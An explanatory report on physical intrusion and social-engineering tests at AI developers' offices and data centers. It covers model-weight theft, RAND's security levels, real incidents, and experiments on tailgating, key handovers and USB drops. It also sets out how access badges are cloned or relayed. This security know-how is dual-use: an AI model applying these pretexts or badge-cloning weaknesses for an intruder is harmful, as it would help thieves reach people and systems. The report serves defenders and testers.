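# Physical intrusion and social-engineering tests of AI developers' offices and data centers

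## What these tests are and what they protect at an AI developer

A physical penetration test is an authorised attempt to enter a building, or a restricted area inside one, without being stopped. The client pays for it to find weak doors and careless habits before a thief or spy does. Banks and government agencies have bought such tests for years, and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, can buy them too. A frontier developer's distinctive asset is its model weights, the very large set of numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

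Many of these tests use social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access or information. The pretext is the false identity or story the deceiver uses, such as being a contractor who has come about the air conditioning or a new employee who left a badge at home. Phishing is deception by message, usually an email, meant to get someone to reveal a login, take an action or run harmful software. It can also be done by phone. A red team imitates a real attacker against an organisation, usually without most of the organisation's staff knowing, and may combine all of these methods with ordinary hacking. A red team tends to have a goal, such as reaching a particular file, and finds its own way there, while a penetration tester often works through an agreed list of doors.

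A scheduled audit covers some of the same ground. The auditor reads the visitor log, checks that the cameras record and compares the locks with the plan. A guard drill rehearses a response. A supervisor announces an intruder in the loading bay and watches what the shift does. Both cost little and are worth doing, but the client learns little from either about an ordinary afternoon, when the receptionist is on the phone and the stranger at the door has both hands full. The client needs an unannounced test for that, with no warning to guards or ordinary staff. Unlike an audit or a drill, such a test carries the risk that people who don't know about it will treat the tester as a burglar. In Iowa in 2019, two testers went to jail during authorised work.

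### How an engagement runs

The client and the testing firm first sign a contract that sets the sites, price and dates and assigns liability for property damage and injuries to testers. It also requires the firm to protect its findings, since the final report could help an intruder. The client decides how much to tell the testers beforehand. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, studied how AI developers could protect their models from theft and advised well-defended companies to hire an elite outside team, fund it substantially and give it access to the design and code of their systems. An insider already has such knowledge and a patient outsider can acquire much of it, so a team that starts with none spends the client's money learning what a real attacker may already know.

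The rules of engagement then set out in writing the test's places, hours, permitted methods, contacts and stopping conditions. At an office, they might rule out breaking locks, posing as police officers or approaching employees at home. At a data center, they usually forbid testers to touch running machines, because one loose cable can interrupt a service or spoil a training run. The testers also carry a signed letter of authorization to show police or guards that they have permission.

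The client then picks a control group, the few people on its side who know that a test is under way. The group should be small enough that nobody is likely to warn the front desk, but large enough that someone is likely to answer if a guard catches a tester at night and calls the number on the letter.

Reconnaissance can take longer than everything after it. The testers learn what a stranger could learn, such as which entrances staff use and which firms clean the building, and use this to choose a pretext and a time of day. They then try to get in, noting the time and place of each thing that works or fails. They take nothing that matters, because a photograph of an open server cabinet or a harmless sticker on the back of a machine proves they had access as well as theft would.

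The test ends when the testers reach the agreed target, when time runs out, when somebody might get hurt, or when a guard or employee holds firm and the testers have to show their authorization letter. Their report then gives a timeline of the attempt, including the moments when someone noticed something odd and told nobody, which may be more useful to the client than the account of how the testers got past a lock. Careful firms leave out the names of the employees they fooled. The client then changes the lock, the reception procedure or the contract with the guard company, and asks the testers to try again, because without a second test it doesn't know whether the fix works.

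### What an intruder could reach

An intruder in an office can reach employees and their laptops, and overhear conversations. A laptop is most useful to an intruder while its owner is away and still logged in. Phishing-resistant logins, which are tied to a physical key or device so that a fake website cannot capture and reuse them, do not help once the owner has logged in. RAND lists automatic screen locks among its most basic measures. An intruder can also plant hardware in half a minute, and RAND noted that a USB cable on sale for $180 can give full remote control of a device. Badges left around the office can be stolen or copied, allowing an intruder to return until somebody cancels them.

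Thiergart (2025) pointed out in the talk *Security* that a developer's algorithmic secrets, its unpublished methods for building better models, are much harder to protect than its model weights because they can amount to a couple of lines of code. An intruder could photograph them on a whiteboard or overhear them in a meeting.

A data center has few people and many machines. Servers hold the weights on their chips while a model runs, disks store them the rest of the time, switches carry traffic between machines, and management equipment lets administrators restart and reconfigure servers remotely. Someone who gets physical access to the management equipment may be able to do whatever an administrator can. A stolen disk may be less useful. RAND recommends that even a moderately secure developer encrypt the weights and keep the keys in a separate management system, and a thief can't read an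 encrypted disk without its key. If a tester gets past the guards with a disk, the client still has to work out whether a real thief would have obtained the model.

Model weights are also not always kept in guarded places. In May 2025 Thiergart said that AI labs sometimes still kept them on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this would probably become less common until only the data centers had them.

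A stolen copy of a model's weights matters so much because the model is expensive to train but cheap to run. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and doesn't have to gather the data or build up the know-how. Running the stolen model takes only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fill in. In 2024, RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The developer can't monitor how the stolen model is used or refuse requests, and Thiergart added that whoever holds the weights can remove the safety training done before release. The developer also can't get the copy back. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that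 had already permanently leaked.

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which RAND judged makes copying them easier to notice or prevent. This argument is strongest for copies sent over a monitored network. A disk carried out in a rucksack creates no network traffic, so stopping it depends on a locked cage, a guard and perhaps a search at the exit.

### RAND's attack categories and security levels

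RAND's report, the usual reference for this subject, draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and lists 38 ways of stealing model weights in nine categories. The physical category contains seven: gaining direct access to sensitive systems, planting portable devices, accessing company devices in other places, evading entry controls, defeating the protections built into hardware, armed break-in and military takeover. A separate category, human intelligence, covers bribery, extortion, getting one's own candidate hired, leverage over the organisation as a whole, and access that the organisation itself approves. RAND puts social engineering in a third category, the compromise of existing credentials, alongside password cracking, on the view that the deceiver usually wants a login.

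Penetration testers can imitate only some of the attacks on this list. A client can hire them to enter a building, plant a dummy device or lie on the phone, but no ordinary contract lets them blackmail an engineer, and no one offers a test of a military takeover. The experts whom RAND consulted varied much more in their estimates for physical attacks and human intelligence than for digital attacks, so the averages are of limited help to a developer that wants to know how exposed its own buildings are. The experts did largely agree that insiders are a significant source of risk.

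The report defines five security levels by the class of attacker that a system at each level can probably defeat. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Whom a system at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
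| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

At level 2, the developer guards its data centers, logs visitors, secures its offices, runs drills to find employees who ignore the rules, and brings in outside reviewers. This level does not address insider threats, although RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks to a system that has reached it. Physical penetration testing begins at level 3, where RAND asks for tests of facility security, a red team that also plays the insider, and frequent searches for intruders and unauthorized devices in the places that hold weights. Level 4 adds more guards, meticulous logs of all access, and a ban on bringing devices near the weights. RAND offered these measures as a starting point for security teams, not as a complete standard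 or a compliance regime. It also hoped the levels would give some substance to the voluntary safety policies that developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to publish in 2023.

The SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people, is one effort to build on the report. Thiergart leads it with Phil Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology. As of May 2025, it aimed to give American AI companies the option of running at level 5 within three years. Thiergart thought then that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, that a few might have begun on level 4, and that some were much further down. Thiergart called this a personal estimate, since nobody states the levels publicly. If it was right, most of these companies were just reaching the point at which RAND expects physical intrusion tests.

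Thiergart also explained why government secrecy methods transfer poorly to AI developers. Security clearances take too long for the industry, strict compartmentalization would reduce productivity too much, and engineers do not want to live beside a data center in the desert. Offices and data centers will therefore mostly remain separate sites with separate guards, and a test of one reveals little about the other.

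### Real incidents of the kind that tests imitate

In 2024 a group called SweetSpecter, which OpenAI suspected of working from China, tried to phish OpenAI's staff. The group posed as a ChatGPT user with a problem and sent support emails with harmful attachments, which would have let the attackers take screenshots and copy data if an employee had opened them (Fiegerman, 2024, *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*). OpenAI said its existing controls stopped the emails before they reached anyone's corporate inbox. China's government has repeatedly denied American accusations of this sort. If OpenAI's account is right, the filters worked, but the incident doesn't show how staff would have responded, because they never saw the emails. A client that wants to learn how its staff would respond has to let the test messages through its filters.

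The attack of 10 April 2026 involved no deception. In *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent Villalobos (2026) states that at about 3:37 a.m. Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses in San Francisco that belonged to the head of an AI company, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he reached the company's headquarters, struck its glass doors with a chair and, according to security staff, said that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, kerosene and a document with the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. The affidavit does not name the victim or the company, but OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) identifies them as Sam Altman and OpenAI and reports a charge of attempted murder. The federal charges in the complaint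 are possession of an unregistered firearm, which legally includes firebombs, and attempted destruction of property by means of explosives.

Testers can check whether the building's doors hold, how soon a guard arrives, and how long the police take, though they would not re-enact that night. According to the affidavit, the guards confronted him at the entrance, and Villalobos did not describe him entering the building.

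Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The recorder was hidden with toilet paper and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September. The company reported it to the FBI and dismissed an employee, according to Lacsina's *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison.

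Prosecutors allege that Alfozan had no authority to enter the room, where executives often discussed unpublished research and dealings with government. According to the complaint, as reported in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026), he had asked a workplace software tool about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and the whereabouts of its leaders. The complaint also alleges that he entered the room on 5 October and seemed to look behind the television, and that security staff found his unattended bag the same day with a second, similar recorder in it. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

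If the allegations are right, a test of the front door would have missed him, since he worked there. In a more realistic test, a tester with an ordinary employee's badge would leave a dummy recorder in a meeting room, and the company would count the days until somebody found it. By the Justice Department's dates, OpenAI took about two days. RAND's level 3 includes routine searches for unauthorised devices, but their purpose is to protect the model weights, whereas a recorder in a meeting room would capture only conversations.

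On 19 October the magistrate judge, Alex Tse, ordered Alfozan held without bail as a flight risk after prosecutors cited frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that prosecutors later said he had also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones. On 24 November Tse granted release on a $1 million bond, finding that the government's case concerned only the interception of conversations and did not justify jail. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted to finding no new evidence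 of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors answered that the defence was wrong to presume their investigation complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

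## Testing whether someone can walk into an office or a data center

The OpenAI engineer charged over the hidden recorder had his own badge, but a stranger has to get past a series of barriers: the edge of the site, the reception desk, the doors inside and, in a data center, the server hall and the locked cabinets, or racks, that hold the machines. *Social Engineering Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World vs. Cyberspace* (2022), a survey of the research, recommends layered defences because vigilance takes mental effort that nobody can sustain for long.

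Each barrier should stop some intruders and delay the rest until somebody notices them, so at every door a tester records whether it opened and whether anyone questioned the tester. Many testers never pick a lock. "You don't go through strong security, you go around it", Bellovin (2013), a computer scientist at Columbia University, told students in a lecture.

### From the fence to the server rack

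The perimeter should keep out unauthorized people and vehicles and draw attention to anyone who lingers. Around a data center it is usually a fence, a gatehouse and cameras. A city office may have only a pavement outside, where a tester can study the building for days without trespassing. In Rapid7's *This One Time on a Pen Test, Part 5* (2018), a tester recalls watching employees arrive from the car park and noting how they dressed, where they wore their badges and which entrance they used. The tester then moved to a coffee shop across the street to see the badges more closely.

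Fences mostly fail at the gate. A delivery driver leaves it open, a guard waves through a van that looks right, or a camera records everything while nobody is watching. The tester brings back time-stamped photographs from inside the fence and the number of minutes before anyone came over. That response time may matter more than the photographs, because no fence delays a determined person for long.

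Reception should establish who a visitor is, confirm with an employee that the visit is real, and then provide an escort and a badge that looks different from a staff badge and stops working the same day. Testers usually try to get round the confirmation. Posing as a contractor helps, because real contractors often work for the landlord or a maintenance firm and the receptionist may not know whom to ring. In ASIS International's *2023 Access Control Research Report*, a survey by an association of security managers, 42% of organisations had linked their door system to their visitor system. Elsewhere somebody has to remember to cancel the visitor's badge. A tester who gets through keeps the badge as evidence. The visitor log entry is also evidence, and may show a false name, no host and no departure time.

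Every controlled door past reception should open for one authorised person and close behind them. Tailgating, or entering behind someone who has opened the door, works no matter how good the lock is. Typically, an intruder dressed for a delivery asks an employee to hold the door or follows without the employee noticing. Service Canada, a government agency, tells its staff to use their own cards and make sure the door locks behind them, even though holding it would be polite.

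Many people know they shouldn't let strangers follow them through secured doors but do it anyway. Alcatraz (2026), a company that sells door security, commissioned a survey of Americans in August 2026 in which 37% said that someone without a credential had followed them through a secured door. While 53% said they would not hold such a door for a stranger, 25% said they would probably let a stranger in if the stranger expected it. The company benefits from worrying answers, so these figures are a rough guide at best.

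A tailgater never presents a badge, so the door log for that hour looks normal. The client finds the unlogged entry by comparing the tester's timeline with the log and the camera footage, which is easier where the door and camera systems are connected. In the ASIS International survey, 54% of organisations had connected the two.

Propping open or forcing a door should set off an alarm, and a guard should go and look. Testers often find that the alarm works but the guard stays at the desk. If the fire door beside the smoking area sets off an alarm twenty times a day, guards learn to clear it without getting up. A tester can measure the response without deceiving anybody by holding a door open at an agreed time and recording how many minutes a guard takes to arrive, if one comes.

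The server hall should admit only people with a reason to be there that day, one at a time. Many operators use a booth whose outer door has to close before the inner one opens, and ask for a fingerprint or code as well as a badge. Tailgating into such a booth is hard, so the likelier weak spot is contractor access. Cooling engineers, electricians and cleaners all need to come in, and their employers decide whom to send. The tester therefore mostly looks at whether the guard checks the visitor against an approved work order, whether anyone asks who issued the order, and whether the escort stays for the whole job. Equipment deliveries deserve the same attention, since a rack doesn't fit through a one-person booth and has to come in another way.

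Rack locks protect equipment from people who are allowed in the data hall. They matter most under colocation, where a developer rents space in another company's data center and other tenants' staff may walk the same aisles. These locks fail for mundane reasons, such as a technician leaving a cabinet open after a repair, one key opening the whole row, or the key hanging in an office that everyone can enter. A tester can prove access with a photograph or a sticker.

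Most public accounts of such failures come from people who sell tests. KPMG's advisers, writing in Compact, describe users as the weakest link in security and say that ordinary hacking tests often overlook them. In iTnews' *Inside social engineering tests*, the security specialist Ellsmore argued that a company was unlikely to be compromised by someone walking through its office. Ellsmore would rather pay for testing applications and training staff, and added that few organisations could stop their own employees from stealing data. That may well be right for an ordinary business, and the recorder at OpenAI, if the allegations hold up, supports Ellsmore's view. But a frontier developer probably faces a different risk from most companies, because rivals and foreign governments are interested in what is on its whiteboards.

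### Experiments with laptops, keys and USB drives

The best numbers come from the University of Twente in the Netherlands, where researchers spent several years deceiving their colleagues. Trajce Dimkov lent laptops to thirty randomly selected staff members, telling them it was for a user survey. The borrowers agreed to keep the laptop chained to the desk, lock the room when leaving it, and set a password. Dimkov then sent students to steal the laptops. According to *Stealing for science* (2012), a university press release, the students made sixty attempts and succeeded in thirty.

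Some students found an unlocked room. Others persuaded a cleaner or caretaker to open one, posed as technicians, or claimed to have left their own laptop in a supervisor's office. There were thirty thefts and thirty borrowers, so persistent students seem to have taken nearly every laptop eventually, unless some borrowers lost more than one.

The university's guards knew about the experiment in advance, so that no student would be jailed. This makes the result harder to interpret, because guards who know about a test may watch more closely than usual or may ignore a student carrying a laptop downstairs.

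In *Alignment of Organizational Security Policies*, Dimkov (2012) compared more than 30 tests, run over three years, with two years of theft records from two Dutch universities. In *Laptop theft*, an earlier paper from the same project, Dimkov, Pieters and Hartel (2010) concluded that cameras and access control played a limited part in security and that employees' awareness did the most to stop thieves. Hundreds of outsiders walk through a university every day, so a camera there mostly records strangers who are allowed to be present.

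In *Two methodologies for physical penetration testing using social engineering*, Dimkov, van Cleeff and colleagues (2010) warned that a badly run test can upset employees, invade their privacy, damage their trust in the organisation and lead to lawsuits. They proposed two ways to run tests with less effect on staff, and tried them out over two years.

In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (2015), Jan-Willem Bullée, also at Twente, worked with Montoya and other colleagues to send 31 testers to the offices of 118 employees and ask for their office keys. Some employees, chosen at random, had received a warning beforehand about how this kind of deception works and what to do about it. Of the unwarned employees, 62.5% handed over their keys, compared with 37.0% of the warned. These percentages fit 45 of 72 unwarned employees and 17 of 46 warned ones. With groups that small, the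 true benefit of the warning could lie anywhere between about 8 and 43 percentage points. Half of the testers also used authority to persuade people, which a later paper says they conveyed through their clothing, but it made no significant difference.

*Physical location of smart key activators* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2018) reports a version of the test without warnings. Twenty-seven students, aged 21 on average, visited 116 researchers in two buildings. They posed as facility management staff investigating faulty electronic locks, said their check had reset the researcher's key, and offered to take it downstairs for reactivation. Sixty-eight researchers (58.6%) let them take it.

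People did not give up their keys more readily when the reactivation point was further away. The average distance was about 26 metres for those who complied and 27 for those who refused, so extra reactivation points would not have helped. Nobody accompanied the tester or tried the key in the door to check the story. Some of those who refused said they didn't know the person asking. Bullée recalled in the University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017) that staff often handed over the whole ring, including the keys to their home and car.

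Few people expect to behave this way. Bullée describes a survey of academic researchers in the Netherlands in CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, in which only 3% said they would hand their office key to a stranger. A client will learn very little about how its employees would react to an intruder by asking them.

The University of Twente's *PhD Defence Jan-Willem Bullee* (2017) gives figures of 58.62% and 36.96% for 162 people. These appear to combine the 116 researchers in the 2018 paper with the 46 warned employees from 2015, rather than come from a new experiment. The 2018 study excluded professors, secretaries, support staff and laboratory staff to avoid disrupting their work, so it doesn't show how receptionists or guards, whose job is to deal with strangers, would respond.

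An intruder who needs only one key can ask several people. If each warned employee has a 37% chance of complying, the chance that at least one of three complies is 75%, compared with 95% for unwarned employees. This assumes that employees who refuse take no further action. If one of them calls security, the intruder may never reach the next office, so a good test report counts employees who reported the stranger separately from those who only refused.

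Warnings also wear off. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues had testers phone 48 employees and try to talk them into installing software from an untrusted website. About 46% of those who had not been warned did so, compared with 9% of those warned one week earlier and 55% of those warned two weeks earlier. The last two percentages are consistent with 1 person in 11 and 6 in 11, groups too small to establish the exact timing. Bullée advises repeating the training with fresh material, because repeating the same message can backfire.

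An intruder who can't enter a building may still be able to get a device inside by leaving it for someone to pick up. For *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find* (2016), Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues left 297 USB drives around a University of Illinois campus in April 2015. The drives held web pages that notified the researchers when someone opened them, without running any code on the finder's computer. People took 290 of the drives (98%) and opened files on 135 (45%). Someone connected the first drive within six minutes, and the median time to connection was 6.9 hours.

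The researchers put the success rate between 45% and 98% because a finder might plug in a drive without opening anything. The top of that range looks too high. By the researchers' own count, 36 of the 54 drives that finders returned had never been in a computer, so at most 254 drives, or 86%, could have been plugged in. Results also vary widely by place, with rates from 17% to 75% in earlier drops elsewhere.

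Tempting labels such as "confidential" made no significant difference. Finders opened 29% of the drives that carried a return address and 45% of those with no label, though the difference could be chance. Of the 62 who answered a survey, 68% said they had wanted to return the drive, which fits with what the Twente students found about helpfulness. Only seven of the 62 were staff and nearly all the rest were students, so a company can't use this study to estimate its own rate. A company can also lower the risk by setting its laptops to refuse unknown USB devices. If it has done so, a tester should check that the block works, because that tells the client more than another count of employees who plug in a drive.

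### Offices and data centers compared

Strangers are common in an open-plan office. Job candidates, new hires and caterers come and go, and in a company that has doubled in size within a year nobody knows everyone. There are few doors between reception and the desks, and much of what an intruder wants is left in the open. An intrusion test here mostly measures whether anybody will approach a person without a visible badge and ask who they are. The Twente key experiments apply fairly well to this setting, though AI company staff differ from Dutch academics.

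Guards at a data center have a list of who may enter. A stranger inside stands out when anyone is there, but a very large hall may be empty at three in the morning. Cameras, booths and door alarms therefore matter much more than they did against the laptop thieves at Twente, and a test mainly checks whether people follow procedures when a plausible contractor gives them a reason not to.

Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, counts physical access as one of six layers of security for AI data centers, alongside hardware, networks, models, software and geopolitics. Lee also notes that companies are putting new data centers, especially those for training, in more remote places in states such as Indiana, Iowa and Wyoming, to be near power plants. If the police are further away, the site's guards have to handle an intrusion alone for longer, and a test can measure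 how long that would be.

The most alarming public claims about these sites come from a 2025 report that Edouard and Jeremie Harris wrote for Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Perrigo described a redacted version for TIME in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. The Harrises argued that all of the top AI data centers were vulnerable to sabotage and model theft. One attack, whose details they redacted, might cost as little as $20,000 and could disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. Many critical components come mostly or only from China and have long waiting lists, so even modest damage could take months to repair.

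The evidence for this came from a year of research, including one visit to a data center run by a top US technology company, alongside former US special forces members who specialise in cyberespionage. The research also included interviews with national security officials, data center operators and people who had worked at AI companies. Interviewees described one AI data center where attackers had stolen intellectual property, and another where attackers had targeted a component whose loss would have closed the site for months. A former OpenAI researcher described two weaknesses that could let a foreign state steal model weights. One of these weaknesses had gone unaddressed for months after somebody reported it internally.

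A single visit can show that one site is vulnerable. The claim about every site rests on the interviews and on features the sites share, such as the imported parts. Perrigo gives no count of attempted and successful entries. OpenAI replied that the claims about it appeared outdated. The report also cites researchers who thought security at the leading labs had improved somewhat over the previous year, though not nearly enough to withstand a foreign state.

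Edouard Harris also warned that companies might end up with dozens of data centers that nobody can upgrade to the necessary level of security, which is a reason to start testing while a site is still under construction. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich that draws on 21 experts, argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. The report lists tampering with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation as one of several neglected threats.

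Impostors are especially hard to spot on a construction site because hundreds of people from many firms work there, the crews keep changing, and everyone wears the same helmet and vest. The future server hall may not have a door yet. The builder should register every worker, check identities daily and record who delivered what. A tester can try to enter the site without being on the register. With the client's permission, the tester can also hide a harmless dummy device in a wall or cable tray and see whether inspectors find it before the builders close the wall. A real device that inspectors missed could stay there for the life of the building.

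Grunewald and Gershovich found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centers. The client and tester therefore have to agree before the test on what counts as passing.

### What a result proves

One successful entry proves that a particular tester with a particular cover story could get in that day. The client can act on it immediately because the report shows where the weakness is. But one entry doesn't reliably show how often intruders would get in, because a site that stops 19 out of 20 intruders still has a 5% chance of letting in a single tester.

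Clients tend to read too much into a test in which nobody gets in. Suppose every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, regardless of how the others turn out. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest true success rate still compatible with the result |
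|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |

So after three failed attempts the site might still let in more than half of intruders, and after ten it might let in a quarter. Few developers will pay for sixty attempts on one building. Government programmes that send covert testers to many buildings come closer to that number. A real attacker may also try more than once. If each attempt at a site has a 25% chance of success, somebody who can try five times without raising the alarm has a 76% chance of getting in.

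Real attempts are not independent, which usually makes the evidence weaker than the table suggests. The same small team tends to make all of them in the same week, with similar pretexts, against the same few guards. If every attempt during a given guard's shift would turn out the same way, the client learns no more from ten attempts spread over three shifts than from three attempts, and the ceiling rises from 26% to 63%.

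When a client hires only one tester, the result depends partly on who that tester is. In the 2018 key experiment, all the students used the same script, but one got 12 keys in 14 attempts and another got 6 in 17. Luck probably explains part of that gap, since those two were extremes among 27 students.

One attempt can also change the next. When a guard catches a tester, other staff hear about it, and later failures show how the site behaves when it is on alert. During the USB experiment, a student posted a photograph of one of the drives on Facebook on the second day, and someone who appeared to work in IT was soon warning people online not to plug them in. A failed attempt can also make the next one easier, because the tester has learned more about the building. Spreading the attempts over several months and varying the testers, shifts and pretexts removes some of this dependence, but not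 all of it.

Findings also go out of date. Guards leave, or the client gives the contract to a cheaper firm. A team moves to another floor, a new wing opens with its own entrance, and employees who felt foolish after the last test forget about it, perhaps within weeks, judging by the phone experiment. A new test after a change of guard company or floor plan is therefore likely to be more useful than an annual one on a fixed date.

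## Testing whether access badges can be copied

With a copied badge, an intruder can enter in the middle of the night and return the following week, without waiting for someone to open the door as a tailgater must. Each time, the door log records the name of the employee whose badge was copied.

### How a badge opens a door

A badge contains a chip and an antenna. The reader on the wall powers the chip through a magnetic field, and the chip sends back an identifying number. The reader passes the number along a cable to a controller, a computer that is usually on the secure side of the wall. The controller checks the number against a list from a central database, which records who may open which door and when, and either releases the lock or keeps it shut.

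An access system has to check that a badge is genuine and that its owner is allowed in. A copied badge defeats only the first check. The intruder gets the same permissions as the owner, so a cleaner's badge may be more useful to copy than a researcher's.

The oldest cards still in common use send the same number to any reader that powers them, and anyone who records the number can make a duplicate. An intruder can do this without touching the badge. *Guidelines for the Use of PIV Credentials in Facility Access* (Ferraiolo, Mehta and colleagues, 2018), published by the US standards agency NIST as SP 800-116, cites a demonstration in which a reader small enough to hide in a briefcase read a contactless smart card from 25 centimetres away. An intruder can also ask for the badge, and the Twente researchers' success in borrowing office keys suggests that many people would hand it over.

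NIST's guidelines for the smart cards that US federal employees carry no longer accept reading a fixed number from the card as a check, because it gives "little or no" confidence in who is holding the card. They give the same rating to a guard's visual check of the printed card.

### Encryption that failed

MIFARE Classic, a card from the chipmaker NXP, added encryption, using a secret cipher of NXP's own design with a 48-bit key. Garcia (2008) reported NXP's figures that about 200 million of these cards were in use and that they made up roughly 85% of the contactless smart card market. Trying every key at a million per second would take about nine years, but researchers worked out the cipher and found flaws in it, and soon the most serious attack recovered a key in under a second.

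System integrators replied that an attacker would have to interfere with a live exchange between card and reader and would be noticed. Garcia, van Rossum and colleagues then described four attacks that needed only wireless access to the card.

Newer chips haven't fixed the security of MIFARE Classic. In 2020 a Chinese manufacturer released a compatible chip meant to resist all known attacks that need only the card. In 2024 Teuwen, then at the security firm Quarkslab, found a hardware backdoor in the chip that exposes every key the customer has set. Quarkslab reported finding cards with this chip in many hotels in the United States, Europe and India, and concluded that the MIFARE Classic protocol is broken on any card.

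### Why cards with secret keys still fail

Newer cards prove that they hold a secret key without sending it. The reader sends the card a random number, the card uses its key to compute an answer, and the system checks the answer. Replaying a recorded exchange fails because the next random number will be different.

On the federal cards, the chip signs the random number with a private key, and the system checks the signature with a matching public key, which doesn't need to be secret. Someone who copies all the readable data from such a card still can't produce the signature. Most commercial building cards use a cheaper design in which the card and the door system share a secret, so a thief can look for it in either place.

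Manufacturers ship readers and cards with default keys, and many customers never change them. Anyone who extracts a manufacturer's default key can more easily forge badges for every customer that still uses it. Pen Test Partners, a security testing firm, says that even the most secure products come with default keys, and that a custom key makes copying a badge highly impractical.

Researchers have twice extracted secret keys from badge systems made by HID Global, a large American manufacturer. Meriac (2010), in *Heart of Darkness*, explained how to extract the keys common to all standard-security cards in HID's iCLASS range, but withheld the keys themselves to give customers time to move to a stronger setting. In *High Intensity Deconstruction*, a talk at the DEF CON hacker conference, Javadi and Draffen (2024) reported that after seven years of work, they and Aaron Levy had recovered secret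 keys from iCLASS SE, the successor HID introduced in 2011. The keys came from a tamper-resistant chip with a high security certification. Javadi and Draffen said most US government agencies and Fortune 500 companies use the product, and gave customers guidance on reducing the risk.

Six months before the talk, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had published two notices about weaknesses in the same product line, which HID had reported itself. According to CISA's *HID Global Reader Configuration Cards* (2024), anyone who got close to the cards that installers use to set up readers could extract the keys and use them to create credentials. Neither notice listed any known attacks. The severity scores were a moderate 5.3 and 5.9 out of 10, partly because an attacker has to be near the equipment, so they offer little reassurance to a client worried about people walking into the building.

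HID's advice depended on whether customers had their own keys. Those who did, and who had kept their configuration cards secure, needed only to stay vigilant. HID told customers using its standard key to consider changing the keys in all their readers and badges, and promised a free upgrade to its programme of customer-specific keys. It also advised customers to destroy configuration cards they no longer needed and to stop readers accepting further changes from such cards.

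A customer that changes its keys can still be vulnerable if its readers accept older types of card. Many readers do, because companies replace badges gradually and then forget to disable the old type. CISA's *HID Global Encoders* (2024) explains that the data from a modern card, such as HID's Seos or NXP's DESFire, is not enough to clone it. But an intruder may be able to copy that data to an older type of card, which will open the door if the reader still accepts that type. IPVM's *HID Standard Profile Makes 13.56 MHz SE / Seos As Vulnerable* (2023) reported that most HID readers were vulnerable to this and that at least three commercial offerings, one of them by mail, had exploited it in the previous 18 months. HID told IPVM that it knew of no such security incidents and recommended disabling unused card types.

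An intruder may be able to open a door without copying a badge. Haskins and Stevado (2023), in *Unlocking doors from half a continent away*, relayed the radio messages between a genuine Seos badge and a distant door over the internet. The badge answered the door's challenge correctly, and its key never left the chip. Strong keys don't prevent this attack, but requiring a PIN helps because the intruder still has to enter it.

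### Hotel locks and the cost of a fix

The best-documented case of a whole lock system failing comes from hotels. Hotel locks matter to AI developers because their staff travel with laptops, and RAND's list of physical attacks includes accessing company devices away from the office. In March 2024, Wouters, Carroll and colleagues published *Unsaflok*, which disclosed weaknesses in dormakaba's Saflok locks. With any one keycard from a hotel, even an expired one, an attacker could make a pair of cards that opened every door there and drew back the deadbolts. The flaw affected more than three million locks at over 13,000 properties in 131 countries.

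Saflok calculated some of each card's keys from the card's serial number alone, so anyone who learned the formula could read and clone a card. The usual practice is to mix a secret master key into the calculation, so that a thief who extracts one card's key compromises only that card. To forge a master card, the researchers also had to defeat another layer of encryption. *System 6000™, Ambiance™, and Community™*, from dormakaba, acknowledges that this layer was vulnerable too.

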